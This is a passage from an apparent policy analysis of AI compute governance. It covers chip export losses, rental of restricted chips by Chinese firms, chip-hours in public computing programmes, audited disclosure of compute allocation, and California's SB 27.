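Those B200s are equivalent to about 170,000 H100e, so other buyers lose about 1.7 H100e for each H200 made for China. IFP treats the whole loss as American. The United States has three-quarters of the world's AI compute. If only that share of the B200s would have gone there, the American loss is about 1.3 H100e per H200, still more than China gains. The result depends on memory supply being completely fixed. If half of the memory for the H200s came from extra production, the American loss would fall to about 0.6 H100e.

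The US government defends controlled H200 sales more on grounds of market position than of chip supply. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. McGuire replies that the United States has little reason to sell H200s to keep Huawei out of the market, because Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia.

### Renting chips that China cannot buy

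A Chinese company can legally rent chips that it is barred from importing. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s (about 34,000 H100e) through a Japanese cloud company. The B200's TPP is far above the limit in the January rule. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad make up more than a third of the compute available to China.

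The US government can attach conditions about remote use when it licenses chip exports to foreign data centres, though it has rarely used that power. It has little authority over rentals of chips inside the United States, because nothing is exported. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the legal meaning of "export" to remote access, wherever the chips are. If the Commerce Department issued rules under the new power, cloud companies would have to check who their customers are.

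The House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act by May 2026, when Tan wrote, but the Senate had not. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that lawmakers introduced a narrower bill in June, under which cloud companies could voluntarily report suspected misuse. It also reports that Chinese customers could still rent compute. If the Senate doesn't pass the Remote Access Security Act before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

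Supporters of restricting chip rental say that a ban on buying chips makes little sense if the same buyer can rent them. Tan adds that closing off rental would make permission to buy chips a stronger bargaining tool. Opponents expect that China would retaliate, perhaps by restricting rare earths again, and that foreign data centres would switch to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork. American agencies would also lose any intelligence they gain from Chinese customers' use of American clouds.

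Tan also notes that individual renters may be too small to matter. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which Tan considers orders of magnitude too few to train new frontier models. That is true of the largest models. If the chips are B200s running at 40% of peak, they would need almost eight years to match Grok 4's training compute. But at that rate they could reach the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in about eight weeks.

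A limit on chip rental has to count operations over time instead of chips. Tan suggests stricter checks once a renter exceeds a certain amount of compute. That would require cloud companies to share records, because a customer could otherwise split its work between several of them or rent through shell companies.

### Public computing programmes

Governments usually announce public computing programmes by the number of chips, but researchers receive chip-hours. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public machine at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, each about as fast at arithmetic as an H100. They supply at most 47.7 million chip-hours a year. If jobs occupied 73.5% of those hours, the same share as at the University of Chicago, researchers would get about 35 million.

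That is enough to give 1,000 researchers four chips each all year, or 10,000 researchers less than half a chip each. One training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 7 million chip-hours, a fifth of the total. An announcement of 5,448 chips could mean any of these, so a programme should also publish who is eligible, how many applicants it accepts and the largest job it allows.

A programme can also announce capacity that it doesn't control. China's national computing platform, for example, could assign work to only a small part of the compute it monitored.

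Long queues can hold researchers back even if the programme delivers every hour it promised, so it should also report waiting times, separately for small and large jobs.

Judging by Khandelwal and colleagues' benchmark, an engineer who helps a team replace default settings with the best ones can help it as much as quadrupling its compute allocation, and the gain carries over to later projects. A government that spends its whole budget on hardware may therefore get less research than one that buys fewer chips and hires people to help users.

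### Reporting compute by purpose

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies publish how they divide their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and that independent auditors verify the figures. Companies would record every job, with its user, chip type, chip-hours and, where relevant, the model and data. They would convert the chip-hours to a common unit, classify the jobs by purpose and publish each purpose's share of compute, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects classified as not improving capabilities.

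Dean and Larsen want to slow AI development by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable. They illustrate the report with two hypothetical allocations:

| | Without slowing | With slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities, including customer answers reused for training | 66% | 20% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
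| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The main weakness is misclassification. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but admit that they can't define the boundary precisely. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could easily go in either category. If half of the "other research" in the right-hand column also made models more capable, the true share would be 25.5% instead of 20%. A company could misclassify projects without lying, because its staff would have a reason to describe borderline ones as safety work.

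Dean and Larsen think additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If the 6% is a share of all compute, an allocation reported as 20% could be as high as 26%. In a companion post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors would also have to look for compute that a company leaves out. Outside estimates of a company's fleet are far too rough for this, so auditors would need records of purchases, rentals and electricity.

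The choice of unit can change research's measured share of compute as much as misclassification can. Suppose a company uses H100s for research and an equal number of Rubins for customers. Research gets 20% of the compute measured at 16 bits, 10% at 8 bits and 5% at each chip's fastest number format.

A cap on research's share of the fleet also loosens as the fleet grows. If research falls from 66% to 20% of a fleet that quadruples every year, research regains its original amount of compute after about ten months. With the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean consider, this takes about 13 months. That fits their rough estimate that such a cap would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. A longer delay would require a limit on total research compute, or a share that keeps falling.

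*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a California bill, introduced on 8 December, that would turn part of this proposal into law. Starting in April 2027, it would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier AI research. The bill doesn't yet specify the cap. Lifland and colleagues support it and advised one of its sponsors, but they warn that developers could choose whichever way of measuring compute gives the lowest research share. Independent checks of the published allocations would begin only in October 2028. The bill also exempts work on models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a developer could move research to smaller models as algorithms improve.

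### Measures for each aim

| Policy aim | Common measure | More suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Find the most advanced models | Training compute above a fixed number | Training compute relative to the largest recent runs, followed by capability tests |
| Judge the risk of a model in use | Training compute | Tests with the tools and computing time that users will have |
| Limit another country's training | TPP of each chip | Total H100e exported, with a separate limit on links between chips |
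| Limit another country's inference | TPP of each chip | Total memory bandwidth exported, or measured tokens per second |
| Protect domestic chip supply | Number of chips exported | H100e of newer chips that the exports delay |
| Control remote access | Location of the chips | Operations per customer over time, added up across cloud companies |
| Give researchers more compute | Number of chips announced | Chip-hours delivered per eligible researcher, with waiting times and the largest job allowed |
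| Slow capabilities research | Share of compute used for research | Total research compute in a fixed unit, with audits of classification and hidden chips |
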